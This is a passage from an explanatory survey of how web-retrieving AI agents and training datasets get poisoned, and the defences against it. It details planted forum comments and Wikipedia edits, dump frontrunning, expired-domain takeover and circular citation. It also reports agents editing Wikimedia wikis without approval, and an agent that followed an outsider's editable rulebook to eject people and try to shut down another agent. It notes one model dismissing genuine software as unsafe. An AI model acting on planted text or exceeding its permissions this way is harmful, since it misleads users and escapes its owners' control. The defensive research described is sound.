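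The choice of model limits the findings more. All three systems wrote with GPT-4o-mini, which was already old when the paper appeared. The exposure results should hold up reasonably well with a newer model, because exposure depends mainly on what Google returns, but the results on what the model writes after exposure may not.

The study also contains very little about Wikipedia. Reddit supplied 54% to 71% of the user-written pages that each system retrieved. The study grouped Wikipedia with Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora in a category that made up less than 9% of those pages and under 2% of everything retrieved. The study's percentages therefore describe forum comments. They are compatible with the counts in which Wikipedia is the most cited domain, because the study's queries were about choices such as a brunch spot or a vacuum cleaner, for which an encyclopedia is little help.

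Wikipedia also allows a kind of edit that GEOSTORM didn't simulate. A Reddit commenter can only add to someone else's thread, but a Wikipedia editor can replace existing text, as the editor of the dosing page did with 40 mg. Replacement could be more effective because it removes the right figure from the page. It could also be less effective, because an agent that reads a dozen other pages about the medicine will probably find the right figure on some of them, whereas no page contradicts a recommendation for a restaurant that doesn't exist. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

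The researchers also did not measure how long a planted comment would survive moderation or how long a page keeps its place in search results. Moderation, lost rankings and the time a search engine takes to pick up a change would each lower exposure in practice. However, the researchers always put the false text at the end, and an attacker who got a comment to the top of a thread might do better.

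### Questions about supplements

After an early draft of the paper became public, moderators of a subreddit on medical supplements said that people were already planting comments to influence AI answers, and tightened their rules. Zhang and colleagues then tested that subject separately. They collected 460 questions from Reddit posts asking whether to take a particular supplement or drug, keeping only questions about compounds with little or no authoritative evidence. An AI model reworded the questions for Co-STORM, the research agent. The false text recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

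Co-STORM retrieved the false text for 99 of the 460 questions, cited it for 97 and named the compound in 46 reports, or 10%. That is a third of its rate in the main test, almost entirely because it retrieved the text for 21.5% of questions, down from 60.6%. Once it had retrieved the text, it named the compound 46.5% of the time, close to the earlier 50.6%. The questions covered many different compounds, so they had fewer pages in common than 11 versions of one question about Mexican food. An attacker therefore needs more pages to reach a broad subject. But a 10% rate in this field is more worrying than a 30% rate for questions about brunch, because someone who asks about a thinly studied drug has few good sources to set against a bad one.

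### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to block the platforms, which removes this route for those sites. When Zhang and colleagues ran Co-STORM on all 176 questions with the eight platforms blocked, it didn't search further to make up for the missing pages.

| Average per question | No blocking | Platforms blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
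| Length of report, in words | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources, from 0 to 1 | 0.604 | 0.585 |

A language model scored the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. Blocking lowered the score by 0.04 on a five-point scale, a tiny drop, though the researchers say that blocking degrades reports. They reply that the score mainly reflects the quality of the writing and would hardly reflect the loss of first-hand experience. They may be right, since a report on cancelling Comcast is probably worse without accounts from people who have tried it, but they haven't shown it. By their own numbers, an operator who cares about accuracy in medicine or finance would lose little report quality by blocking. Blocking doesn't protect against edits to other editable sites, or to ordinary sites that someone breaks into.

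A second model could check each retrieved passage for manipulation. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many model calls this would add but didn't report how much false text it would catch. Checking only the user-written pages would increase calls by 7% to 11%, and checking every page would increase them by 33% to 61%. Smaller, purpose-built classifiers would need less compute, but they require labelled examples that nobody has yet collected, and every false alarm would discard an honest comment that names a brand.

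Older poisoning methods often produced garbled text, which a program can detect by its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a passage. The researchers used three perplexity-based detectors to compare 300 snippets containing false text with 300 clean ones of similar length. The poisoned snippets tended to have lower perplexity, so a filter that discards high-perplexity text would remove real Reddit users' writing and keep the advertisement. Discarding low-perplexity text instead would also be unreliable, because given one poisoned and one clean snippet, the detectors would pick out the poisoned one only 62% to 68% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

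The last defence was to look for signs of manipulation in the finished report. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, poisoned reports scored 0.86 to 0.89 for similarity to the clean report on the same question. Clean reports on different questions within one topic scored only 0.72 to 0.80. The researchers conclude that a poisoned report doesn't stand out. The comparison favours that conclusion, because two answers to the same question should resemble each other more than answers to different questions. Two clean runs of the same question would have been a better baseline. The conclusion is still probably right, since one extra recommendation changes little in a 500-word report, and an operator has no clean copy to compare it with. The researchers measured the effect on report quality only for blocking, because they never ran the other filters as part of a working system.

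### Differences between models

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, and their results show how much the second half of the WARP equation can vary. They wrote 44 questions on health, finance, law and consumer technology, each of which invites a recommendation. Their framework, SearchGEO, runs each question once without an attack and once under each of six kinds of attack, for 308 cases per model. The attacks replace one or three of the ten search results with false pages that promote a particular product or service. An attack succeeds only if the model's answer recommends that product or service, so naming it is not enough.

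The attackers in SearchGEO publish their own pages and can't edit Wikipedia or any other high-authority site, so the results apply only indirectly to edits to trusted pages. The experiment also assumes that the attackers' pages reach the search results, so it doesn't measure how likely that is.

| Model | All attacks | One fake institution | Three agreeing pages | Three pages citing one another |
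|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 13 | 13.4% | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% |

The other three kinds of attack used text hidden in a page's code or a search snippet that didn't match its page, and they averaged under 3%. Models have learned to ignore hidden instructions fairly well, but they do much worse with false evidence that looks ordinary, which is also how a planted comment or a bad wiki edit looks.

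Scores ranged from 0% to 31% across models, so WARP's figures for GPT-4o-mini can't be assumed to hold for another model. The low scores also have different causes. Claude-Sonnet-4.6 often flagged that the false pages looked coordinated and answered from the other pages. The GPT models searched little, and Chen and colleagues suspect that they relied on their training instead. That works for established products but gives no protection on subjects the training didn't cover.

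A smaller experiment supports this suspicion. The false pages promoted an invented add-on for AI agents, and a bad answer would include the command to install it. GPT-5.4-mini, which had almost never been misled in the main test, recommended the add-on in all ten cases, while Claude-Sonnet-4.6 refused in all ten. But Claude-Sonnet-4.6 was also unhelpful when the search results were clean, and in eight of ten such cases it wrongly dismissed the genuine software, or the option of using an add-on with it, as fake or unsafe.

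When three pages cited one another but the model still didn't recommend the product, 15% of the answers moved noticeably in the product's favour. Asking a model to check its own answer is unlikely to reveal the problem. After successful attacks on questions about consumer technology, models rated the credibility of their own answers at 0.61 on average, while a separate model that had no information about the attack rated the same answers at 0.30.

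Chen and colleagues also tried a defensive prompt that told models to examine sources, cross-check claims and watch for planted instructions. It lowered the success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini-3-Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, found something similar using ten shopping agents and a collection of 72,039 clean pages. Defensive prompts made the agents check more, but this rarely led them back to a sound answer. The agents were also worse at recognising bad evidence when several false pages seemed to confirm each other.

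False pages succeeded much more often against Gemini-3-Flash when they appeared to come from more sources. One false page from a set of agreeing sources succeeded 39% of the time, two 55% and three 77%. Repeating a single fake institution's page up to three times made no difference, and neither did its position in the results. By contrast, Schuster and colleagues found that repeating one account's claim was nearly as persuasive as adding a second account. Their models had to choose between two conflicting tables, while Gemini-3-Flash had other search results to draw on, and the copies it was given visibly came from the same place. Neither result suggests that the models checked whether agreeing sources were independent.

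### An invented championship

Ron Stoner used this weakness on the live web. In early 2025 he registered a domain for about $12 and put up a press release, written by a language model, announcing that he had won the world championship of the card game 6 Nimmt! As far as he knows, no such championship exists. He then added a paragraph about the claimed victory to the game's Wikipedia article, citing the new site as its only source. The work took about twenty minutes. When he asked several chatbots with web search who the world champion was, they gave his name.

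Stoner made up the claim, published it on his own site, and then copied it into Wikipedia, which cites the site. A reader who follows the citation finds two pages that agree, but their agreement is not evidence for the claim because both got it from Stoner. This is called circular citation, where a source appears to confirm a claim that it supplied.

Counting sources is misleading when one source copies another. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each of two sources is wrong one time in ten. If they are independent, both are wrong about one time in a hundred. If the second merely copies the first, both are wrong one time in ten, and the second adds no evidence. A system that sees only the two pages can't tell these cases apart. It would have to trace each page's claim to its origin and count origins instead of pages, which is far easier with a record of when each passage appeared and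 who wrote it.

Stoner's test shows that the trick can work, but not how often. It is an anecdote supported by screenshots, and it has no control. He doesn't report asking the chatbots before he made the edit, or testing the website and the Wikipedia paragraph separately. The site's address was the game's name, so a search engine might have found it without Wikipedia. He doesn't say how many times he asked, or whether any chatbot declined to answer. He also deliberately chose an easy target, a narrow question with perhaps ten relevant pages on the web and no true answer to compete with his.

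SearchGEO supplies some of the missing comparison. Its attack with three linked pages has the same structure, with a fake institution, a review that cites it and a forum post that cites both. On average it succeeded 37.2% of the time, against 24.8% for three pages that agreed but weren't linked. The links seem to have made the pages more convincing, when they should have been a hint that all three had one origin. Two of the three Gemini models, however, resisted the linked pages slightly better than the unlinked ones. None of the pages was on Wikipedia, so the extra trust that a real encyclopedia article would bring remains unmeasured.

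### Whether a reviewer would notice

An attack on a live page works only while the text stays up. Stoner's paragraph lasted from early 2025 until minutes after he published his account in 2026, but one obscure article isn't enough to estimate how long such text usually lasts.

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) describes a method for writing false passages that a RAG system will retrieve and that still read naturally. In a small study with a sample of 150, reviewers rated 78% of these passages as likely to survive review, against 12% of those from an older method that produces clumsy text. The reviewers agreed fairly well, with a score of 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

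Qian calls the result preliminary, and it is weaker than the 78% figure suggests. The reviewers judged the passages in a simplified setting, and nobody submitted them to a real site. A Wikipedia editor on patrol also sees which account made the change, what it replaced and what it cites, any of which can reveal that a passage is false. The comparison with the older method is also weak, since almost any fluent text would beat it. In a larger study of 600 documents, people still found Qian's passages somewhat more suspicious than genuine ones, although chance could explain the difference (p ≈ 0.064). The safest reading is that reviewers can no longer rely on clumsy writing to spot false text and have to check the claim itself. That takes longer, and a page with few visitors may have nobody to do it.

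### AI agents as editors

In all these cases a person decides to plant the text. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, reported that AI agents had been editing its wikis too. The Foundation believes OpenAI operated the agents. Its chief product and technology officer, Selena Deckelmann, said her team began to investigate after reading reports of unauthorised agent activity elsewhere (Muncaster, 2026, *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*).

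The Wikimedia Foundation said that the agents' edits "were not published to pages with visibility to general readers" and that almost all of them were tests in sandboxes, the areas that wikis set aside for practice. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the statement at length. The Foundation reported no false statement in any article. Some of the coverage is less specific and makes the edits sound worse than they were. For example, Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, opens by saying that agents attempted to edit Wikipedia pages.

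A few more serious edits changed the configuration of a citation tool, which the Foundation thinks the agents wanted to use as a proxy to fetch data from other sites. Agents also tried to misuse Etherpad, a public note-taking tool that the Foundation hosts, for the same purpose, but failed. Wikipedia permits automated editing if the operator discloses it and the community approves, but nobody had sought approval for any of this. The Foundation found no sign that the agents had compromised its systems or data, or used its sites to coordinate with one another.

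The agents' reading had a larger effect than their writing. They made millions of automated requests and crawled millions of pages. The Foundation says this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May that affected the query service for Wikidata, its database of structured facts. OpenAI didn't respond to Greig, but told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that it had so far found no confirmation of a link between its agents and the outage (*OpenAI не нашла доказательств связи своих ИИ-агентов со сбоем в Wikimedia*, 2026).

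None of this activity is poisoning. The Foundation warned that agents could make misleading edits at scale, which its volunteers would have to find and undo, but it did not report observing this. It also stressed how hard it was to investigate the activity and identify who was behind it. For systems that rely on wikis, what is new is that the same kind of software now reads these pages and also edits them without permission. If an agent left a mistaken note on a public page, that agent or another could later retrieve the note and treat it as outside evidence. This would be unintentional circular citation, though the Foundation reported no case of it.

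## Snapshots and old revisions of edited pages

A snapshot taken before an editor reverts (undoes) a bad edit keeps the error after the live page is corrected. On the dosing page this happened by chance, but an attacker who knows when the next snapshot will be taken can cause it deliberately.

### Frontrunning a snapshot

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack called frontrunning, in which the attacker edits a page shortly before a snapshot is taken. The snapshot keeps the edit even if a volunteer reverts it on the live page ten minutes later. The term comes from finance, where it means trading just ahead of an order that one knows is coming.

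Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping the live site and instead offers dumps, which are downloadable copies of the whole encyclopedia. The paper, which also covers expired domains, studied dumps as training data, but developers build RAG collections from them too. One bad article probably matters more in a RAG collection than in training, where it is mixed with billions of other words.

In 2022 the copying of English Wikipedia started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. The software sorted articles by identification number and split them into blocks, and several programs worked through one block each, in order. The Wikimedia Foundation published live progress reports, so anyone could see when a run began, and the pace hardly changed from one run to the next. Carlini and colleagues could therefore forecast the time t at which the software would copy article i:

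t(i) ≈ start of this run + (t(i) in the last run − start of the last run)

If the software copied an article five hours into the last run, it would reach that article about five hours into the next.

The dumps don't record when each article was copied, so the researchers worked it out from the public list of edits. The copy must fall between the last edit the dump includes and the first one it leaves out. For a single article those two edits may be days apart, but the programs copied articles in order, so edits to neighbouring articles narrow the gap. Estimates of past copying times were off by at most 27 minutes on average. Forecasting the next run usually added up to about 30 minutes of error. An attacker could therefore place an edit within about an hour of the copy.

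Whether the edit would survive that hour depends on how fast volunteers revert it. Carlini and colleagues identified reversions among all edits to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 by looking for words that editors typically use in their comments when reverting. About half of the reversions came within five minutes and 90% within a day, but 32% took more than an hour. They assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it, which understates the delay when the damage was older.

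The two measurements combine into an estimate of how often a timed edit would get into the dump:

A(a) = (1/|D|) · Σ (1 − p(i, a)) · (1 − m(i, a))

D is the set of articles, and a is how far the attacker shifts the edit from the forecast time. The probability that an edit made too early is reverted before the copy is p, while m is 1 if the edit is made too late for the copy and 0 otherwise. To be pessimistic, the researchers used the latest plausible copying time to calculate p and the earliest to calculate m. With the best choice of a, the result was 0.065, or 6.5% of articles.

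Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts, so nobody could alter 6.5% of it this way. The figure is more useful as the average chance that one timed edit to one article succeeds. As an estimate of that chance, it is probably low, because an attacker can try the same article again. But the researchers chose the best value of a with hindsight, while a real attacker would have to estimate it from earlier dumps.

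They repeated the analysis for 35 other languages. The rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 Wikipedias were easier to frontrun than the English one. Smaller wikis take less time to copy and change less between dumps, which makes the copying times easier to predict. A low rate doesn't always mean that a wiki is hard to frontrun. On some small wikis, such as the Slovak and Slovenian ones, edits are so infrequent that the researchers could only roughly estimate the copying time, and their pessimistic method produces a low rate when the timing is uncertain.

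Carlini and colleagues thought a live test on Wikipedia would be unethical, so they worked entirely from published dumps and edit records. Their percentages are therefore estimates that nobody has checked with real edits.

### Random order and a one-day hold

The researchers proposed two changes to the timing. One is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker can't predict when the software will reach a given page. If false text stays up for Δ hours and the copying takes L hours, the chance that the copy falls in that interval is Δ/L. Carlini and colleagues put the average review time on English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours, which for a 24-hour run gives

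1 − Δ/L = 1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.90

so random order would protect roughly 90% of articles. The error on the dosing page also lasted 2.5 hours, and a randomly timed copy that day would have caught it about one time in ten.

The undefended attack's figure of 6.5% of articles is a floor, because it rests on pessimistic assumptions about how well the attacker can time edits. An attacker who edited within the hour before the snapshot would succeed about a third of the time, since 32% of reversions take longer than an hour. Random order would cut that to about a tenth, so it is still an improvement even though the 10% of articles it leaves exposed is more than 6.5%.

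The 90% is probably a little generous. If one reversion in ten takes more than a day, those slow cases add at least 2.4 hours to the average, which leaves almost no time for the others. Protection would also be weaker against someone who uses several accounts to restore the text each time an editor removes it.

The other proposal is to copy the articles, hold the copy for a day, and apply any reversions made in that time before releasing it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%, so one-fifth as many would get through. The dosing page, copied at 11:00 and repaired at 12:30, would have been corrected before release. Only changes by trusted editors should be applied during the hold, because an attacker could otherwise use the extra day to remove good text.

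Both calculations leave out bad edits that nobody ever reverted. A false statement that no one has noticed has no reversion time, so a one-day hold would catch less than 90% of all bad edits.

### Slow reversions

Random copying order and a one-day hold work only if somebody notices the edit within about a day. On a quiet article, a mistake may go unnoticed for six months. A 24-hour copying run will then capture the false text whenever it reaches the page, and a one-day hold will end long before the correction. Carlini and colleagues expect attackers to choose such articles, or languages with few moderators. A subtle edit can also go unnoticed on a busy page. Readers spot an insult immediately, but a date changed by one year looks normal to anyone who doesn't know the correct one.

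A more recent count shows how long the slow cases can take. In *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, Wikimedia engineer xcollazo (2026) measured the delay for 467 million reverted revisions on all of the Foundation's wikis, using data up to March 2026.

| Time until reversion | Share of reverted revisions |
|---|---|
| Up to 48 hours | 55.1% |
| 2 to 7 days | 6.6% |
| 7 to 30 days | 8.4% |
| 30 to 90 days | 6.9% |
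| 90 days to a year | 9.5% |
| More than a year | 13.4% |

For 35.4% of the revisions, the reversion came in a later calendar month than the edit. In those cases, a snapshot made on the first of every month would usually have copied the rejected text, even if the editor hadn't timed the edit to the snapshot.

These figures overstate the problem for vandalism. They cover dictionaries and other projects as well as Wikipedia, and every kind of edit over the wikis' whole history. On the Cherokee-language Wiktionary, 99% of about 340,000 reversions came in a later month, which on so small a wiki suggests automated maintenance. The engineer also counted a reversion whenever a page returned to exactly its earlier text, while Carlini and colleagues looked for comments in which an editor reported a reversion. For deliberate damage to English Wikipedia, their figure of 90% reverted within a day is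 the better guide, though it is more than four years old.

### How Wikimedia makes its copies in 2026

Staff at the Foundation were worried about accidental copies of vandalism before anyone had published on frontrunning. In September 2020, a staff member proposed in *Okapi* (RBrounley_WMF, 2020) five versions of each wiki for companies that reuse its text, each holding back new edits for a different length of time. An edit that ORES, the vandalism-scoring software of the day, scored as harmless would wait less time than one by an anonymous user.

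| Version | Wait for an edit with a good score | Wait for an anonymous edit |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | None | None |
| Freshest | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Fresher | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| Safer | 3 hours | 12 hours |
| Safest | 6 hours | 1 day |

An anonymous user with enough earlier edits could skip the longer wait, and the required number rose from 5 to 100 across the levels.

The Foundation's researchers objected that nobody had tested the waiting times. One thought six hours was almost certainly wrong for at least some wikis, because the right wait depends on how many people read, edit and watch a page. Another pointed out that ORES was good at detecting slurs and junk characters but could not judge whether a vaccine's release date was correct. Edit counts were easy to game, and many people can share one anonymous address. The researchers also disliked putting the Foundation's name on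 a version called "safe". They advised the Foundation to publish the scores and let each customer set its own rules.

Wikimedia Enterprise, the commercial service that grew out of the project, now works much like that. Its *API Changelog* shows that since May 2024 its feeds have included a revert-risk score, which estimates the probability that editors will revert the latest edit. Its *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* suggests that customers use the score to decide whether to take an edit or wait for the next one. The feeds also mark new articles that search engines shouldn't list yet, a status that lasts up to 90 days unless an experienced editor approves the page sooner. The help page *What are Credibility Signals* says these signals are not filters or verdicts on which edits are good, so a customer who ignores them gets the newest text whatever its score.

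The scores are also hard to use. In a sample record published by Wikimedia Enterprise, an editor with 1,632 earlier edits tidied a summary box in the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics. The model gave the edit a 72% chance of being reverted. A customer who held back every edit above 50% would have held back that one, and probably many other ordinary changes to busy pages. In a 2025 analysis on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation's public task tracker, Wikimedia staff calculated a separate threshold for each wiki to aim for a false-alarm rate of 15%. At that rate, a customer would hold back about one acceptable edit in seven.

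According to the documentation for Wikimedia Enterprise's *Snapshot API*, updates for paying customers start at midnight UTC every day, while free accounts get a new copy on the first of the month. A customer who takes every daily update would keep a reverted edit for about a day instead of a month, but daily updates that start at a published hour also give attackers many more chances to time an edit. Copies may contain a few deleted articles until the next update.

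In January 2026, the Foundation decided to release free dump files from a new system and to stop the mid-month run (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). It marked the old full-content files as deprecated but kept the old file of current articles, which many tools depend on. Running once a month instead of twice gives an attacker half as many opportunities, but a bad copy now remains the newest one for a whole month, up from at most 19 days.

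Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I* describes a new system in which a stream of edits feeds large internal tables, and the software writes the dump from those tables instead of going through the live articles in order. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*, one of the tables holds the current revision of every page on every wiki and is updated daily. The timing estimates from 2022 therefore may not apply to the new files, which could help or hinder an attacker. If the software exports every page as it stood at a single known moment, an attacker no longer has to estimate when the dump will reach a particular article.

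Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the vulnerability before Carlini and colleagues published, but the Foundation appears to have adopted neither remedy. Its published plans for the new dumps mention no random order and no hold for review. The design allows up to two days between an edit and the finished files, but this is a processing-speed target, and the plans don't provide for applying late reversions. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) records that the Foundation added SHA-256 hashes. These reveal a damaged or altered download but don't protect against frontrunning, because a dump with a false sentence in it still has a valid hash.

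### Rejected revisions at permanent addresses

A wiki also keeps old copies of its own pages. When an editor reverts a Wikipedia edit, the rejected revision keeps its number and its permanent address. Administrators hide some revisions, such as those containing private information or extremely offensive language, but ordinary mistakes and most vandalism remain available so that anyone can check who changed what.

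The rejected text is a problem for retrieval systems because it still has an address on the trusted host. The 400 mg version of the dosing page would pass any list of allowed domains that included the site. An attacker would only need to save the false edit once and later get the system to follow a link to that revision, for instance from a forum post or a citation. The edit wouldn't have to stay up or be timed to a snapshot.

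Search engines seldom list old revisions, because the wiki software marks them as pages not to be indexed, so an agent is unlikely to find one by searching. The risk comes mainly from links that a user or another page supplies. A person who opens such a link sees a notice above the article that the revision is old, but software that requests the article's source text doesn't receive the notice.

To avoid answering from a rejected version, a system has to find out more than whether the address is genuine:

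1. It reads the revision number and asks the wiki for the page's current revision. If the numbers match, the text is current, though it may also be minutes old and unchecked.
2. If they differ, it looks at what happened next. Most old revisions were perfectly acceptable and are merely out of date, while some were reverted.
3. It checks whether the particular passage it wants to use is still in the current text, or how long it lasted.
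4. It repeats the check if it keeps the passage, because editors may reject the text later.

Reversions are easy to detect when an editor restores a page exactly. The software stores a hash of every revision, so if the hashes on a page run A, B, A, somebody has rejected B. The comparison has to go back a long way, because an editor may undo vandalism within five minutes by restoring a version that is years old. Of 174,012 edits to English Wikipedia on 15 March 2026, xcollazo found 3,491 that matched a text from the previous 48 hours and 8,931 that matched a text from any time. A check limited to two days of history would miss 61% of the matches.

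Exact matching also misses partial repairs. The repaired dosing page has an extra line and therefore a new hash, so the bad revision doesn't count as reverted. Detecting the correction would require comparing the dosing passage itself.

The Wikimedia Foundation publishes a monthly record that marks reverted revisions, described in its *Analytics Datasets*. Each release covers the whole edit history since 2001, because a change today can alter the status of an edit from ten years ago. The record is good for cleaning a stored collection, but monthly releases are too slow for checking last night's edit.

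### Commits shown under another project's name

Code-hosting sites have a related problem. Programmers record each version of a project as a commit, identified by a hash of its contents and history. On GitHub, the largest such site, anyone can copy a public project and add commits to the copy, which is called a fork. GitHub stores a project and its forks together, so a commit that exists only in a stranger's fork can appear at an address containing the original project's name.

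The wiki address leads to text that the project once displayed and then rejected, while the code address can lead to text that the project's maintainers never accepted and may never have seen. GitHub shows a warning on the commit's page that the commit isn't on any of the project's branches (its current lines of development), but a program that fetches the file directly doesn't receive this warning.

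Pinning a dependency to a commit hash, as developers often recommend, guarantees that the file is the one in that commit but doesn't show who approved it. The author's name doesn't prove this either, since whoever makes a commit can type any name into that field. A system should check whether the commit is part of one of the original project's own branches or releases and, if the maintainers sign their work, whether the signature is valid. An installation guide or settings file from a fork would fail that check even though its address looks official.

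There is no documented case of an AI system giving a wrong answer because it retrieved a rejected wiki revision or a commit from a fork, or of an attacker frontrunning a Wikipedia dump to influence an AI system. Both are possible because the addresses and copying schedules exist, but nobody has measured how often retrieval systems follow links to rejected revisions or fork commits. A wrong answer of this kind would also be hard to recognise afterwards, because its citation would lead to the expected site.

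### Advocacy within the rules

All of these defences depend on somebody rejecting the edit, but editors have no reason to reject some edits. Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a volunteer group, adds sections on animal welfare to existing Wikipedia articles, including those on McDonald's, the politician Dianne Feinstein and the African Development Bank. By 2026 it had made 125 such edits on 115 pages. The additions were factual and within Wikipedia's rules, so a random copying order or a one-day hold would rightly let them through.

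Researchers tested in 2026 whether text like this affects language models that train on it. The study covered training, not retrieval. In one test they trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 118 of the animal-welfare texts and 118 unrelated Wikipedia articles, then estimated how much each text had influenced the model's handling of 170 questions. In each of five training runs, the ten most influential texts for questions about animal welfare all came from the volunteers. For other questions about the same organisations, such as how many stores a supermarket chain has, only about half of the top ten did, as expected by chance.

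Another test measured perplexity on animal-welfare text (lower is better). A model trained only on the volunteers' sections scored 8.4, compared with 11.9 for the original model and 12.4 for a model trained on the unrelated articles.

The results are believable but modest. Training on a subject makes a model better at predicting text about it. The researchers had no animal-welfare text by other writers for comparison, so they can't separate the effect of this group's wording from that of the topic. They measured how well models predict text, not what a chatbot tells people. They argue that large commercial models have already absorbed the edits, but they tested only small models, and in the perplexity test the model trained only on the volunteers' text.

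In a retrieval system the effect would be more direct, because the model reads the added section when it answers. A question about a restaurant chain could bring up a paragraph on its egg suppliers that wasn't there a year earlier. That paragraph could make the answer better or more slanted, depending on the question and on which other true facts about the company are missing because nobody organised to add them. A revert-risk score can't distinguish these cases, since an edit that follows the rules should score well in both.

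## Fixed addresses whose contents change

A rejected wiki revision keeps both its address and its text, but most web addresses, including pinned ones, stay the same while the text behind them changes. People easily mistake a permanent address for permanent contents. Carlini and colleagues, whose paper also covers the timed edits to Wikipedia dumps, compare this to confusing two declarations in the C programming language, one that makes the stored value constant and one that makes only its location constant.

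### Lapsed domains in image datasets

Many image collections that developers use to train AI are too large to distribute as files, or raise copyright and privacy problems. Their maintainers instead publish an index of image addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. An address where the maintainer saw a photograph of a dog may return something else to a user two years later. Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this difference.

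The simplest way to control an address is to buy its domain name. Domain names are leased, so anyone can register one once its owner stops paying. The buyer can also get a valid security certificate, as the researchers did for domains they bought, so a secure connection doesn't reveal that the owner has changed.

The researchers used two data centres to look up every domain in ten image collections, once in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and worked out which expired domains offered the most images per dollar. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of each collection. In LAION-400M, which lists 408 million images, 0.01% is about 41,000 images.

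| Collection | Released | Images on expired domains | Images that $1,000 would buy (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

Older collections were generally more exposed, because more of their domain registrations had expired. But COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and by the day of its release, someone could already have bought domains holding 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

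An attack like this affects only people who download the images after the domain changes hands, so Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone still did. They bought six expired domains from each collection, answered every request with an error, and logged who sent it. They counted a visitor as downloading a collection only if it requested at least 90% of that collection's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests there. By this strict test, they found more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

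In a simulation on a private copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) without changing their captions made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. The simulation tested an attack on training data, whereas an attacker targeting a retrieval system may need to take over only one page.

The researchers searched two collections for domains that had changed both their owner and their images, and found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack. In Conceptual Captions 3M, the one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who returned an advertisement for every image. In LAION-400M, about 180 million images had changed, but none of the few thousand domains they sampled looked malicious. A small, careful attack could have escaped this search. Attackers do buy lapsed domains for other purposes, such as serving malware from an address that other sites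 still load code from.

The study covered image collections, so it doesn't measure how many allowed domains have lapsed. Lists of allowed domains are far shorter, though. An operator could check the registrations of 100 domains in an afternoon, but not those of the millions of domains in LAION-400M.

### A rulebook in an agent's memory

An AI agent can also keep an address in its own memory, where its owner may never look. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a case from February 2026. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents that ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that gives a language model memory files, messaging and the ability to run commands. The agent in this case, Ash, used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5.

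One of the researchers, who had no authority over Ash, suggested writing a "constitution" with Ash for the chat server that the agents and people used. The text went into a GitHub Gist, a shared web document that the researcher could edit, and Ash saved the link in its memory file. The researcher later added "holidays", days with special rules, and a table of banned members, then told Ash to read the document and act on it.

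Ash emailed another agent to try to shut it down and removed people from the server, including some of the researchers. One holiday allowed it to send professional emails without permission, while another only had it talk like a pirate or a film trailer. When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash gave them the link and explained the rules without anyone telling it to, so a later edit to the constitution could have affected those agents too.

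Ash refused to act on the holidays about half the time. After a refusal, the researcher reworded the rule, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, and Ash eventually complied in every case. An earlier version of the paper, *Agents of Chaos* (2026), gives no figure for refusals and reports that Ash "readily complied". The later account is more detailed and less alarming, but "about half" is not a failure rate, because one person tested one agent and changed the wording after each refusal, and Shapira and colleagues don't give the number of attempts. The case also offers no comparison between models, since the study's Claude Opus 4.6 agents were on a different server and weren't involved.

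The case shows that a saved link can give an outsider lasting influence over an agent. The researcher could change Ash's rules without touching its memory file, and an owner who inspected that file would have found the same link as before. The attack was easier because the study deliberately let untrusted people message the agent, against the advice of OpenClaw's developers. It was also easier because a person told Ash to consult the document each time, so the case isn't evidence that an agent would notice and follow new rules unprompted.

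### Tool descriptions and scheduled instructions

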